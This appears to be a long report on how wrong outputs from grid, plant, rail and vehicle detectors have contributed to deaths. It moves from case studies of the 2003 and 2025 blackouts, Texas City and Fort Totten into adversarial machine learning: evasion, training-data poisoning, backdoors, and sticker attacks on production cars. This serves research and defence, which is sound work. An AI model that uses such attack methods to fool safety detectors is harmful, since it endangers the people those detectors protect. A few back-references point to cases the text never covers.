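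Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland and Akron area, stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and the operators received no further alarms. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements, but the operators had no particular reason to search through them. They had no indication that the alarms had failed, and a lack of alarms was also normal when the grid had no problems.

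When the main server went down at 2:41, the alarm program, still stalled, moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later for the same reason. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had repaired it, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. These were real short circuits, so the relays that disconnected the lines classified them correctly. The error was in the control room, where no alarm reported the losses. At 2:32 the neighbouring utility AEP had telephoned about an earlier, momentary trip on one of the same lines, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system did not show the trip. The regional coordinator could not supply the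 missing information either, because an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger of a monitoring program to fix a problem, then gone to lunch without remembering to switch it back on.

As each line dropped out, its power shifted to the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, although it had no short circuit. Its load was above the emergency rating, its voltage was low, and the flow of reactive power, which makes current lag behind voltage, was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. Together these put the apparent impedance inside the relay's zone 3. The Task Force concluded that the relay had worked as designed, so the false alarm came from its rule.

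This error caused others like it. Each trip pushed more power onto neighbouring lines, lowering their apparent impedance until their relays also treated the overload as a fault. Within five minutes, another thirteen important lines had tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach just as far. By 4:13 p.m., more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The Task Force called these relays, which engineers had installed as backups, the common mode of failure that accelerated the blackout's spread.

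The Task Force found that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, but not that they caused it. An overloaded line fails only after it heats up and sags into something, and one Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rated load. If the relays had left the other lines in service, the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour. Operators or automatic equipment could have used that time to disconnect some customers and keep power on for the rest. FirstEnergy's control room operators knew by 3:45 that their alarms had failed, so they could have done this, but nobody can say whether they would have succeeded.

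### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is a more recent case for checking whether large grid failures generally involve this kind of misreading. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. After an investigation by a 49-member expert panel, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. They include oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generator disconnections in Spain. According to Euronews (2026), the panel treated the grid's inability to control excessive voltage as a key factor. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that it was the first blackout of its kind caused by overvoltage.

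ENTSO-E's list of factors in the Iberian blackout does not include a relay or alarm that misread conditions. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, and if the voltage really was too high, those disconnections were based on a correct reading. They still raised the voltage further by removing generation. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*.

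Small solar installations are a less clear case. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many of their inverters tripped on overvoltage at certain times that day. Such installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission network is within its limits, so an inverter can measure its own voltage accurately and still disconnect when the wider grid has no overvoltage. Digital Substation also lists protection settings among the root causes, which suggests that some thresholds were badly chosen even where the measurements were right.

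Automatic disconnections spread the Iberian blackout, as they did the one in 2003. It is not clear that misclassification played a part in both, and these accounts do not establish whether every disconnection followed a correct measurement.

### Counting deaths from a blackout

Deaths from a blackout are harder to identify than deaths from a car crash. They have scattered causes, such as failed medical equipment, delayed ambulances, or fumes from a generator indoors, and many look ordinary on a death certificate. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number they would expect without the blackout.

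Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, did this for New York City in August 2003. They modelled daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005, in a form that can be simplified to

log(expected deaths) = long-term trend + season + weather + day of the week + β × B

where B is 1 on the days of the blackout and 0 on every other day. The coefficient β captures whatever was different about the blackout days after the other terms have accounted for heat, season and so on. For deaths from non-accidental causes, a β of about 0.226 means that deaths were e^0.226 = 1.253 times the expected number, a rise of 25.3%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11.7% to 40.5%. Accidental deaths rose by 122.1%, with a much wider interval, from 27.6% to 286.8%.

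The total came to about 90 excess deaths. Anderson and Bell found that mortality stayed slightly raised for the rest of August. If the spike had consisted only of very frail people dying a few days early, deaths should have dipped afterwards.

A weakness of this method is that the blackout lasted only two days, and β also includes the effect of anything else unusual about those days. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) instead trained models on deaths from 2010 to 2024 across 22 regions. They used the models to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, then compared the prediction with the actual count. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Portugal showed no clear increase.

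The Spanish result is uncertain. Over the full week, the estimate fell to 72 excess deaths, and the interval ran from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that the blackout brought their deaths forward by only days. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar estimate for Spain of 147 excess deaths over three days, but their interval included zero. Officials reported eight deaths across the two countries, four of them from dangers such as carbon monoxide and fire, which arise when people improvise light, heat or power.

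Blackouts can kill people, and the 2003 estimate of 90 deaths in New York is the stronger of the two. The relay error was one of several failures that led to those deaths, and no method can determine what share of them it caused. Untrimmed trees, stalled software and inattentive monitoring all came before the first false trip, and the city might have lost power even if the relays had worked correctly.

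### A level gauge at Texas City, 2005

In an industrial plant, a wrong reading can lead to deaths much more directly. On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 170 others. Workers had been restarting a 52-metre tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A transmitter reported the liquid level in the tower, but only over a span of about 1.5 metres near the bottom.

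The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the night shift filled the bottom of the tower until the level transmitter read 99%. By then the liquid was about 4 metres deep, above the top of the transmitter's range. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident. A second, separate alarm should have sounded but never did, and nobody noticed.

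The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the valve that drained the tower closed. For the next three hours the true level and the reading moved in opposite directions:

| Time | Level shown to operators | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.64 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.56 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.44 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.41 m) | 48 m |

The readings probably fell because liquid completely covered the transmitter, so its output depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth, and the density fell as a furnace heated the tower. The operator took the false reading as accurate. It matched the drop he expected, since the level usually fell during heating.

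Several other instruments that could have corrected the error were also wrong or missing. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when the true figure was probably zero. The glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for several years. One of the operator's screens showed the product leaving the unit but not the 20,000 barrels a day of liquid entering it. When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups.

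The operator began opening the drain valve at 12:42 p.m., but liquid did not flow out until 12:59. By then, draining the tower made things worse for a time, because the hot liquid leaving it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 they spilled over the top. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a vent system, which released it into the open air. The vent system's high-level alarm had not sounded either.

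A wrong output can be fatal even in an accident that develops slowly, if the error persists. The crew had more than three hours between the restart and the overflow in which a correct reading could have prevented the accident.

The misreading was one of several causes. Supervisors knew that the transmitter was faulty and planned to repair it after the startup, and one of them stopped technicians from finishing their checks of the alarms. The CSB found that the tower should not have been started with its known faults, and that all the deaths occurred in or around trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit. If the trailers had been elsewhere, the same misreading might have destroyed equipment without killing anyone.

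### An undetected train in Washington, 2009

A railway track circuit detects trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails. A train's wheels and axles connect one rail to the other, so the signal does not reach the receiver, and the circuit shows that stretch of track as occupied. The circuit is designed to fail safely. A broken wire or a dead transmitter also stops the signal, causing a false alarm that halts trains when the track is clear.

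On 22 June 2009 a track circuit near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., reported a track as vacant while a train stood on it. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the receiver had picked up a stray signal that electronic modules in the circuit were producing and that mimicked the valid one.

The undetected train lost its speed commands and stopped, which its operator assumed was due to another train at the station ahead. The train behind it was running automatically. Its authorised speed had dropped to zero at 4:56:41 p.m., but at 4:57:20 it returned to 55 mph (89 km/h), the maximum for that stretch. The collision cut the power 48 seconds later. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in the second train's cab, so its operator had probably tried to stop. She and eight other people on her train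 died, and ambulance crews took 52 people to hospital.

The crash met all four conditions under which an error on the road leads to injury.

In 2005, four years before the crash, two near-collisions occurred near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect stopped trains. Archived data later showed that the circuit had had the problem since at least 1988. The transit authority responded with an improved test, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash was familiar with it. The board named both the module failure and the failure to use the test as the probable cause. If crews had run the test after recent work on the Fort Totten circuit, they could have found the fault before the fatal crash.

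### What would change with a learned detector

The reasons to worry about learned detectors in grids and plants are partly inferred from these older systems. The strength of that inference depends on which features of the accidents came from fixed rules and which would remain if a trained network made the decision.

A learned relay would be harder to inspect. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could compare the measured impedance with the relay's settings, see exactly why Sammis-Star had tripped, and then identify other relays with the same weakness. With a learned relay, they could replay the recorded currents and reproduce the error, but they could not tell from the network's thousands of parameters which other conditions would produce it. This loss is real but easy to overstate, because the zone 3 rule was open to inspection for years before the blackout, and the Task Force still found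 that relay settings across the region were not coordinated to limit a cascade.

A learned detector would also depend on past data, which may be misleading. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the tower had been through 19 startups, most of which departed from the written procedure. Operators commonly overfilled the tower and heated it too fast. An anomaly detector trained on those startups would have learned to treat a high level and rapid heating as normal. Past data may also contain no examples of a rare event. Before April 2025, a classifier trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of one caused by overvoltage, unless engineers had simulated it.

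A learned detector might have given earlier warning. At Texas City, liquid was flowing in and almost none was flowing out, yet the reported level was falling. A network trained to predict each reading from the others could plausibly have flagged that combination hours before the overflow, even with the flow meter reading wrong. A relay that tracked how quickly conditions changed might have distinguished a sudden short circuit from a load that had built up over an hour. But engineers could have gained much of this benefit from ordinary rules, such as subtracting the flow out from the flow in. Investigators later used that kind of calculation to work out how full the tower had been.

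Other problems would remain with learned detectors. A detector that received only the stray signal from the Fort Totten circuit would have had no better evidence that a train was there. A learned alarm can stall just as FirstEnergy's did, and operators would not know unless a separate program checked that it was running. Common-cause failure could become worse, because a manufacturer might install one trained network in thousands of relays, all with the same blind spots, whereas the zone 3 relays of 2003 shared a principle but had settings that were chosen line by line. Someone would also still need to act on a correct alarm, and the dismissed telephone call in Ohio and the alarm that stayed on for ten hours at Texas City show that people don't always do so.

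None of these accidents is a documented case of a learned detector in a grid or plant injuring someone. This is only weak evidence that no such injury has happened, because three of the four accidents took place before 2010, when few learned detectors were in service, and fixed rules still make most trip decisions on power lines. The older cases show that wrong outputs from grid, plant and rail detectors can contribute to deaths, sometimes many at once. They don't show how often learned detectors would produce such outputs, so they can't be used to tell whether replacing a fixed rule with a trained one would make people safer or less safe.

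## Adversarial error, and how it differs from random failure and unfamiliar conditions

As far as anyone knows, nobody chose the readings that misled the detectors in the accidents described so far. The stray signal at Fort Totten happened to mimic a valid one, and the glare in front of Tesla's cameras came from the position of the sun. An error is adversarial only if someone chose the input or the training data because it would make the output wrong.

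The pump with the temperature detector shows how this differs from other causes of error:

| Cause | Example | What determines when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | A loose wire spoils one reading | Chance, at a rate that engineers can measure |
| Systematic design fault | The software discards its recent readings whenever the pump changes speed | Certain conditions, which bring the error back each time they recur |
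| Unfamiliar conditions | The plant switches to a product that runs hotter than anything in the training data | How often the world departs from the training data |
| Adversarial error | Someone feeds ordinary-looking readings into the data link while the pump overheats | A person's decision |

These causes can overlap, since an attacker may well exploit a design fault or push the detector into unfamiliar conditions. But an attacker can change how often the error occurs. For example, Cruise estimated how often its collision fault could recur by accident, and that rate would not apply to someone who knew how to trigger the fault.

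The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in its guide to the field's terms, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The guide leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. It traces the study of deliberate errors to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 two groups showed that people could get past simple spam filters by altering their messages. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when teams led by Szegedy and by Biggio independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. They calculated how the output responds to each part of the input, then changed each part in the direction that most increased the error. Szegedy's team named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

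### Average error and worst error

Let x be an input, c(x) its correct label and h(x) the label that the detector gives it. The usual measure of a detector is its risk, the chance of a wrong label on an input of the kind it normally meets:

R = P[h(x) ≠ c(x)]

For an attacker who can change the input by up to a distance r, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define a second quantity:

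R(r) = P[some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

With adversarial error, the attacker first sees an ordinary input and then searches all inputs within distance r of it for one that the detector misclassifies. A single such x′ is enough. If r is zero, adversarial error equals ordinary error. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) points out that adversarial error can never be smaller than ordinary error, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. But ordinary error places no upper limit on adversarial error.

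Suppose a detector receives a temperature in °C to six decimal places and is always right, except that it outputs "normal" whenever the last three digits are 777. Those digits are effectively random, so without an attacker it misses 1 danger in 1,000. But every possible temperature is within 0.0005 °C of one that ends in 777. An attacker who can alter the reading by that much can hide every danger, raising the miss rate from 0.1% to 100%.

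A real network can score highly on ordinary images and still fail completely under attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an image classifier that got 94.78% of ordinary test images right but none of them right under attack, although the attack could change each colour value by only about 3% of its range. Three other networks in the paper, trained to resist such changes, got between 43% and 71% of attacked images right. The test images were pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 pixels across, not road scenes.

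Neither number means much without r. For example, every camera-based detector fails if an attacker may cover the camera with a cloth. Researchers also measure distance and count successes in different ways, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports that the field has no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. A claim that a detector is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the changes it covers.

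### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a detector adds up 100 sensor readings, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1, and sounds an alarm when the total is high enough. A dangerous condition has pushed the score 0.3 above the threshold. Now shift every reading by 0.05. Each shift moves the score by

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

If the shifts go up or down at random, most of them cancel. The typical net movement grows only with the square root of the number of readings:

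0.005 × √100 = 0.05

The alarm still sounds. If every shift goes down, nothing cancels:

0.005 × 100 = 0.5

Now the alarm is silent. Every reading has moved by the same amount as before, and only the pattern of directions is different.

Random noise could in principle do this too. To lower the score by 0.3, at least 80 of the 100 shifts would have to be downward, which is as likely as getting at least 80 heads in 100 coin tosses, or about 1 in 1.8 billion. At one set of readings a second, that would happen about once in 57 years. An attacker can do it on the first attempt, and needs to lower only 60 of the readings if the other 40 stay the same.

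If each of n readings with weight w shifts by ε, random shifts move the weighted sum by about εw√n, while chosen shifts move it by εwn. The chosen shifts move it further by a factor of √n, which is 10 for 100 readings, 100 for 10,000, and about 1,700 for a colour image with a million pixels and three values per pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this argument as the main explanation for neural networks' vulnerability. They first tested it on a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most harmful direction raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

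The same reasoning implies that testing with random noise will miss the problem and training with it will not fix it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a neural network that misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of digits. Training it with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training it on attacked images reduced the rate to 17.9%. According to *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), finding such weak points by random sampling may take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A detector that has withstood years of glitches, dirt and vibration may therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

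The arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum, but a deep network is not a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that such a network behaves almost linearly close to any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite, with the network responding less linearly in the attack's direction than in random ones. Salvatore and colleagues offer another explanation. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that their undefended network confidently labelled "cat" varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways. Most of those images look like noise to a person, and there are so many that any photograph, such as one of a dog or a truck, has some close by. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had smaller regions of such images, which fits the explanation but does not prove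 it.

Larger inputs seem to help the attacker, whatever the mechanism. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels across. The larger the picture, the smaller the change per pixel that fooled the network. For one typical network, the mean squared change fell more than fourfold from the smallest size to the largest. The linear argument, with fixed weights, would predict a far steeper fall, since the number of pixels rose 39-fold.

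A detector that sees only a few dozen readings gives an attacker fewer places to hide a change than a camera does, which matters for grids and plants. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on a network using 85 sets of sensor-style data. The attacks cut its accuracy by an average of 43% with a quick method and 57% with a slower one. The second hardest set to attack contained power-demand records with only 24 readings each.

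Diochnos and colleagues studied an artificial case in which every input is a string of random bits. They proved that if any classifier of 10,000-bit strings is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may flip about 117 bits, just over 1% of the string, can raise its error to 50%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class of image occupies a tiny share of the space of possible images, and that the share shrinks as the images grow, so the assumptions behind proofs of this type do not hold for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the random-bit result a warning about geometry and not a proof that robustness is impossible for real images. Engineers may yet build a detector whose error under attack is close to its average error, but they cannot infer from a low average error that they have done so.

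### What an attacker knows, can change and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. It gives the distance r a practical meaning, and a test result applies only to the attackers its threat model covers.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and testers use them because they show how badly the detector can fail. A black-box attacker can partly make up for not knowing the detector by training a substitute network and finding an input that fools it, since the same input may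 also fool the real one.

The changes an attacker can make vary more from one industry to another. Research on images usually lets the attacker alter every pixel, but only by a limited amount. In a plant, an attacker who has got into one sensor's cable can often send any value on that channel but can't change the others. In the 100-sensor example, lowering a single reading by 3 has the same effect on the score as lowering 60 readings by 0.05. A test limited to small changes on every channel would not cover this attack, though an ordinary range check might catch it, since a drop of 3 on one sensor is much easier to notice.

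*Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) lists three more things that a threat model for industrial control has to specify. The first is how well the attacker knows the physical process. A tank keeps filling while the attacker manipulates its readings, so an attacker who cannot predict the level a minute ahead can disguise only the next moment. The second is timing, because a plant may be easier to attack at some moments than at others. The third is whether a human operator is watching, since a change large enough to fool the detector may be obvious on the operator's screen, although events on a power grid can be too fast for a watching operator to help.

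Missed detections and false alarms may call for different attacks, so the attacker's aim also needs stating. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) treats them as two separate goals for an attacker who has compromised a sensor or its data link: making an anomaly look normal, and making normal readings look like an anomaly. An attacker who wants to hide an overheating pump needs the error at a particular time and for as long as the danger lasts, while one who wants operators to stop trusting the alarm can cause false alarms whenever it is convenient.

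### Changing inputs and corrupting training data

All the attacks described so far change the input to a finished detector. Vassilev and colleagues call these evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters examples before or during training, so that the trained detector itself is faulty. The first known poisoning attacks, in 2006 and 2008, were on software that learned to recognise computer worms and spam.

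In the pump example, if an insider adds records to the training data that show the pump gradually getting hotter with no fault reported, the detector will learn that a hot pump is normal. Nobody then has to interfere with the sensor on the day of the failure, because the detector will misclassify an accurate reading.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that share a distinctive pattern and a false label. The detector learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. It can still classify other inputs correctly, so its average error may hardly change on ordinary test data, which do not contain the pattern. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker needs to influence both the training data and the later input.

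The main difference for safety is that poisoned data affect every car or relay that runs the resulting network, possibly for years, while an altered road sign affects only the cars that pass it. But the attacker has to get the poisoned data past the developer first.

Data can also mislead a detector without any attack. A detector trained on the records of earlier startups at Texas City would have been misled, but its error would not have been adversarial, because the operators who overfilled the tower were not trying to influence what a detector learned.

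### Hard cases

Whether an error is adversarial depends on whether someone intended it. Two stop signs could look the same to a camera even though weather has flaked the paint off one and someone has placed stickers on the other to make a classifier misread it. If the classifier gives both the same wrong label, only the error caused by the stickers is adversarial. No analysis of the images could tell the two errors apart, and retraining on pictures of either sign should help with both.

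The distinction still matters when engineers estimate risk. A road authority can survey its signs and work out how many are badly worn. Wear is no more likely at the junction where a misread sign would do the most harm than elsewhere, but an attacker can choose that junction. If someone put the stickers there as a joke, with no thought of deceiving a machine, the error is accidental.

Sun glare and lasers can both blind a car's camera. If the car then fails to detect a pedestrian, the failure is an adversarial error if someone aimed a laser to cause it, and an accident if the laser came from a light show. The person aiming the laser doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. If the car detects that its camera is blinded and stops, the person has stopped the car without causing a misclassification.

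Another attacker might alter nothing, but know that low sun blinds a certain camera for ten minutes each evening and act during those ten minutes. This is an adversarial error by the definition used here, because the attacker chose the input. The formula for R(r) does not count it as one, because the detector already misclassified the input at r = 0. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) explicitly classes a mistake on an unaltered input as ordinary error. That is a sensible way to measure how much risk small changes add, but a detector with no extra risk from altered inputs can still be attacked by anyone who can find out when its ordinary errors occur.

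The worst possible input can also occur by accident. In the 100-sensor example, 100 independent shifts would almost never all go down. But if all the sensors share a power supply and its voltage sags, every reading could drop by 0.05 at once, and the score would fall by 0.5, exactly as in the deliberate case. This is a random failure with a measurable rate, so it belongs in the average. An ordinary fault can produce the harmful pattern in this example because every reading moves in the same direction. If half the weights were negative, the worst pattern would be a particular mixture of rises and falls, which an accident would be very unlikely to produce.

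Finally, suppose someone steals a stop sign and puts up a genuine speed-limit sign in its place. The car reads the new sign correctly and drives through the junction. Diochnos and colleagues show that three definitions in the literature treat such cases differently, because they compare the detector's output with different things:

- its output before the change
- the correct label before the change
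- the correct label after the change

The swapped sign counts as a successful attack under the first two definitions, but under the third, which Diochnos and colleagues prefer, the detector has made no error. The third seems right here because the sign really has become a speed-limit sign. Swapping it sabotages the road and would fool a human driver too.

However, the third comparison works badly for the pump. If an attacker replaces a reading of 90 °C with one of 60 °C on the data link, "normal" is the correct label for 60 °C, but the pump is still overheating. This is a missed detection, because the danger is physically present when the detector makes its decision. A fixed temperature limit would have missed it too, because the error has nothing to do with machine learning. Replacing the network with a simple rule would not prevent adversarial errors of this kind.

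### Why a second detector helps less than it seems

The standard protection against a detector's mistakes is another detector. Suppose a system has two channels, each with its own sensor and detector, and acts if either of them reports a danger. Each channel misses 1 danger in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same danger

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose that an attack accompanies 1 danger in 100,000. It defeats the first channel 90% of the time and, when it does, defeats the second half the time:

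0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0000045

This adds 4.5 misses per million dangers to the original 1, for a total of about 5.5. In this example, attacks accompany one danger in 100,000 but cause more than 80% of the cases in which both channels fail.

The original calculation was wrong because it multiplied two averages. The chance that both channels miss is the chance that the first misses, times the chance that the second misses *given that the first has*. The second channel misses 1 in 1,000 dangers overall, but 1 in 2 during an attack that has made the first channel miss. The attack is a common cause of both misses, as glare may be for Tesla's two detectors.

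Testing each channel separately would not expose the problem, because attacks raise the first channel's misses only from 1,000 per million to 1,009, which is too small a change to notice. Adding a third channel of the same quality also helps much less than it would if the channels failed independently. If an attack that has beaten two channels beats the third half the time, about 2.25 joint misses per million remain, a reduction by a factor of 2.4. With independent failures, the third channel would reduce joint misses by a factor of 1,000, from one in a million to one in a billion.

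Safety engineers have known about common causes of failure for decades, and they usually address them by making the channels different from each other. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls such diversity a sound and widely used principle, but adds that its value depends on whether the channels fail at the same time and in the same way. With learned detectors, even accidental errors may coincide. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that one cannot assume neural networks are independent, even when they work from different data, though its experiments did not include sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

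Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator and compared ways of merging their results. They show that no voting rule can recover from an error that all the detectors share. A second channel can make only one kind of attack harder, and the rule for handling disagreement determines which. If the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake needlessly. If both channels have to agree, the attacker has to fool only one to hide a pedestrian, but both to make the car brake needlessly.

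### Nobody knows how often attacks happen

The rate of 1 in 100,000 used in this calculation is invented. Engineers get the rate of a random failure by counting failures, but the road deaths described earlier include no known attack to count. If attacks accompany fewer than about 1 danger in 450,000, they add less than the independent figure, and at 1 in a billion they hardly matter.

Recording more encounters would help only a little. Suppose a fleet has met a million dangers without an attack. A standard statistical rule then puts the attack rate, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in a million. At that rate, attacks could still add 1.35 joint misses per million, more than the independent figure. The estimate also depends on the rate staying the same, which is a reasonable assumption for wire corrosion but not for attacks by people. The rate could be zero for ten years and then jump in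 a week because someone has published a method. Some attacks may also go uncounted because they may not be identifiable from crash logs.

The better reply is to stop relying on the rate. In the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use, engineers can assume that the attack has happened. In the example, both channels then fail 45% of the time, so the argument has to rest on something else that limits the harm. A mechanical relief valve opens under pressure regardless of the detectors' output. A shuttle that never exceeds 10 km/h may still hit someone, but is much less likely to kill them.

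This reply can be taken too far. Someone could also cut a car's brake lines or drop a rock from a bridge, and nobody expects carmakers to show that these acts would be harmless. If an attack takes effort, works in only one place and does no more damage than a rock, it seems reasonable to rely on the police and on how few people want to attempt it. That reasoning is much weaker if one discovery could work against every vehicle with the same software, or if the attacker can act from a distance and repeat the attack. The worst outcome is then more severe than any that ordinary vandalism can cause, and a low past rate is little reassurance.

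### Do different networks fail together?

The example also assumed that half of the attacks that beat the first channel would beat the second. Researchers have measured something close to this, which they call transfer, by designing an altered image to fool one network and then showing it to others.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attack methods on the same 1,000 images. The researchers altered the images to fool one network, ResNet-50, then tested them on seven others. A standard method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images and the other networks on 14.5% to 57.9%. GRA, one of the stronger methods, raised that range to 46% to 85%. The attacks generally transferred best to networks built on the same principle as ResNet-50 and worst to vision transformers, which process images differently.

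Put into the redundancy calculation, these results give:

| Method and second network | Chance that the second network also fails | Joint misses added per million dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, least similar network | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Assumed in the example | 50% | 4.5 |
| Stronger method, most similar network | 85% | 7.6 |

So one-half is a plausible figure for two image networks, and all three rows exceed the independent figure of 1 per million. But the conclusion depends on the attack method. An older attack in the same comparison fooled the least similar network only 7.5% of the time, which would add about 0.7.

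Diversity in software thus reduces the problem without removing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks on a malware detector transferred notably less often between different designs. Attackers did better when they trained several substitute networks of different designs and searched for a single change that fooled them all, but this did not guarantee success.

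These experiments are limited as evidence about safety. The researchers fed altered files directly to the networks, with no road, lens or changing distance in between. Every network also received exactly the same altered image, as two detectors behind a single camera would. A car that pairs its camera with a radar is better protected, because a pattern printed on a sign does not alter the radar's echo in the same way, and the chance of both failing together could be far below one-half. That chance would not necessarily be low against an attacker who can reach both sensors, since they could prepare a separate deception for each instead of relying on transfer. Estimating the chance for a particular pair of sensors requires testing attacks on that pair under a stated threat model.

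## Whether induced errors make real vehicles behave dangerously

A misclassification injures someone only if it lasts longer than the time available to correct it, it determines how the vehicle moves, and every other safeguard fails while a person is in the way. Few experiments test an attack through all of these stages, so a high success rate at fooling a network is weak evidence of danger on the road.

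Road signs are a good place to start, because researchers have tried such attacks on cars that anyone can buy.

### Stickers against four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers designed to hide a sign from a car's recognition software. They used four recent models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 because they agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belongs to which model. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs (C2 recognises both), so there were five functions to attack.

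The team rebuilt three published methods of designing such stickers. Outsiders cannot normally inspect a production car's software, so the team designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and relied on them also working on the cars. With five functions to test, this made 30 combinations, and the team tried each three times. They drove the cars at 5 mph (8 km/h) across the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

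In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers failed every time. The other two, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research detector to another.

The published transfer rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successful methods had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its own paper. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

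With only three attempts per combination, a sticker that worked half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing all three, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence. Together, 84 failures in 84 attempts are much stronger evidence, although the attempts were not independent because they shared cars and stickers. Poor copies of the attacks are an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt versions came within about three percentage points of the published rates, or exceeded them, on the kind of test the original papers used.

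### Cars that store a sign once they have seen it

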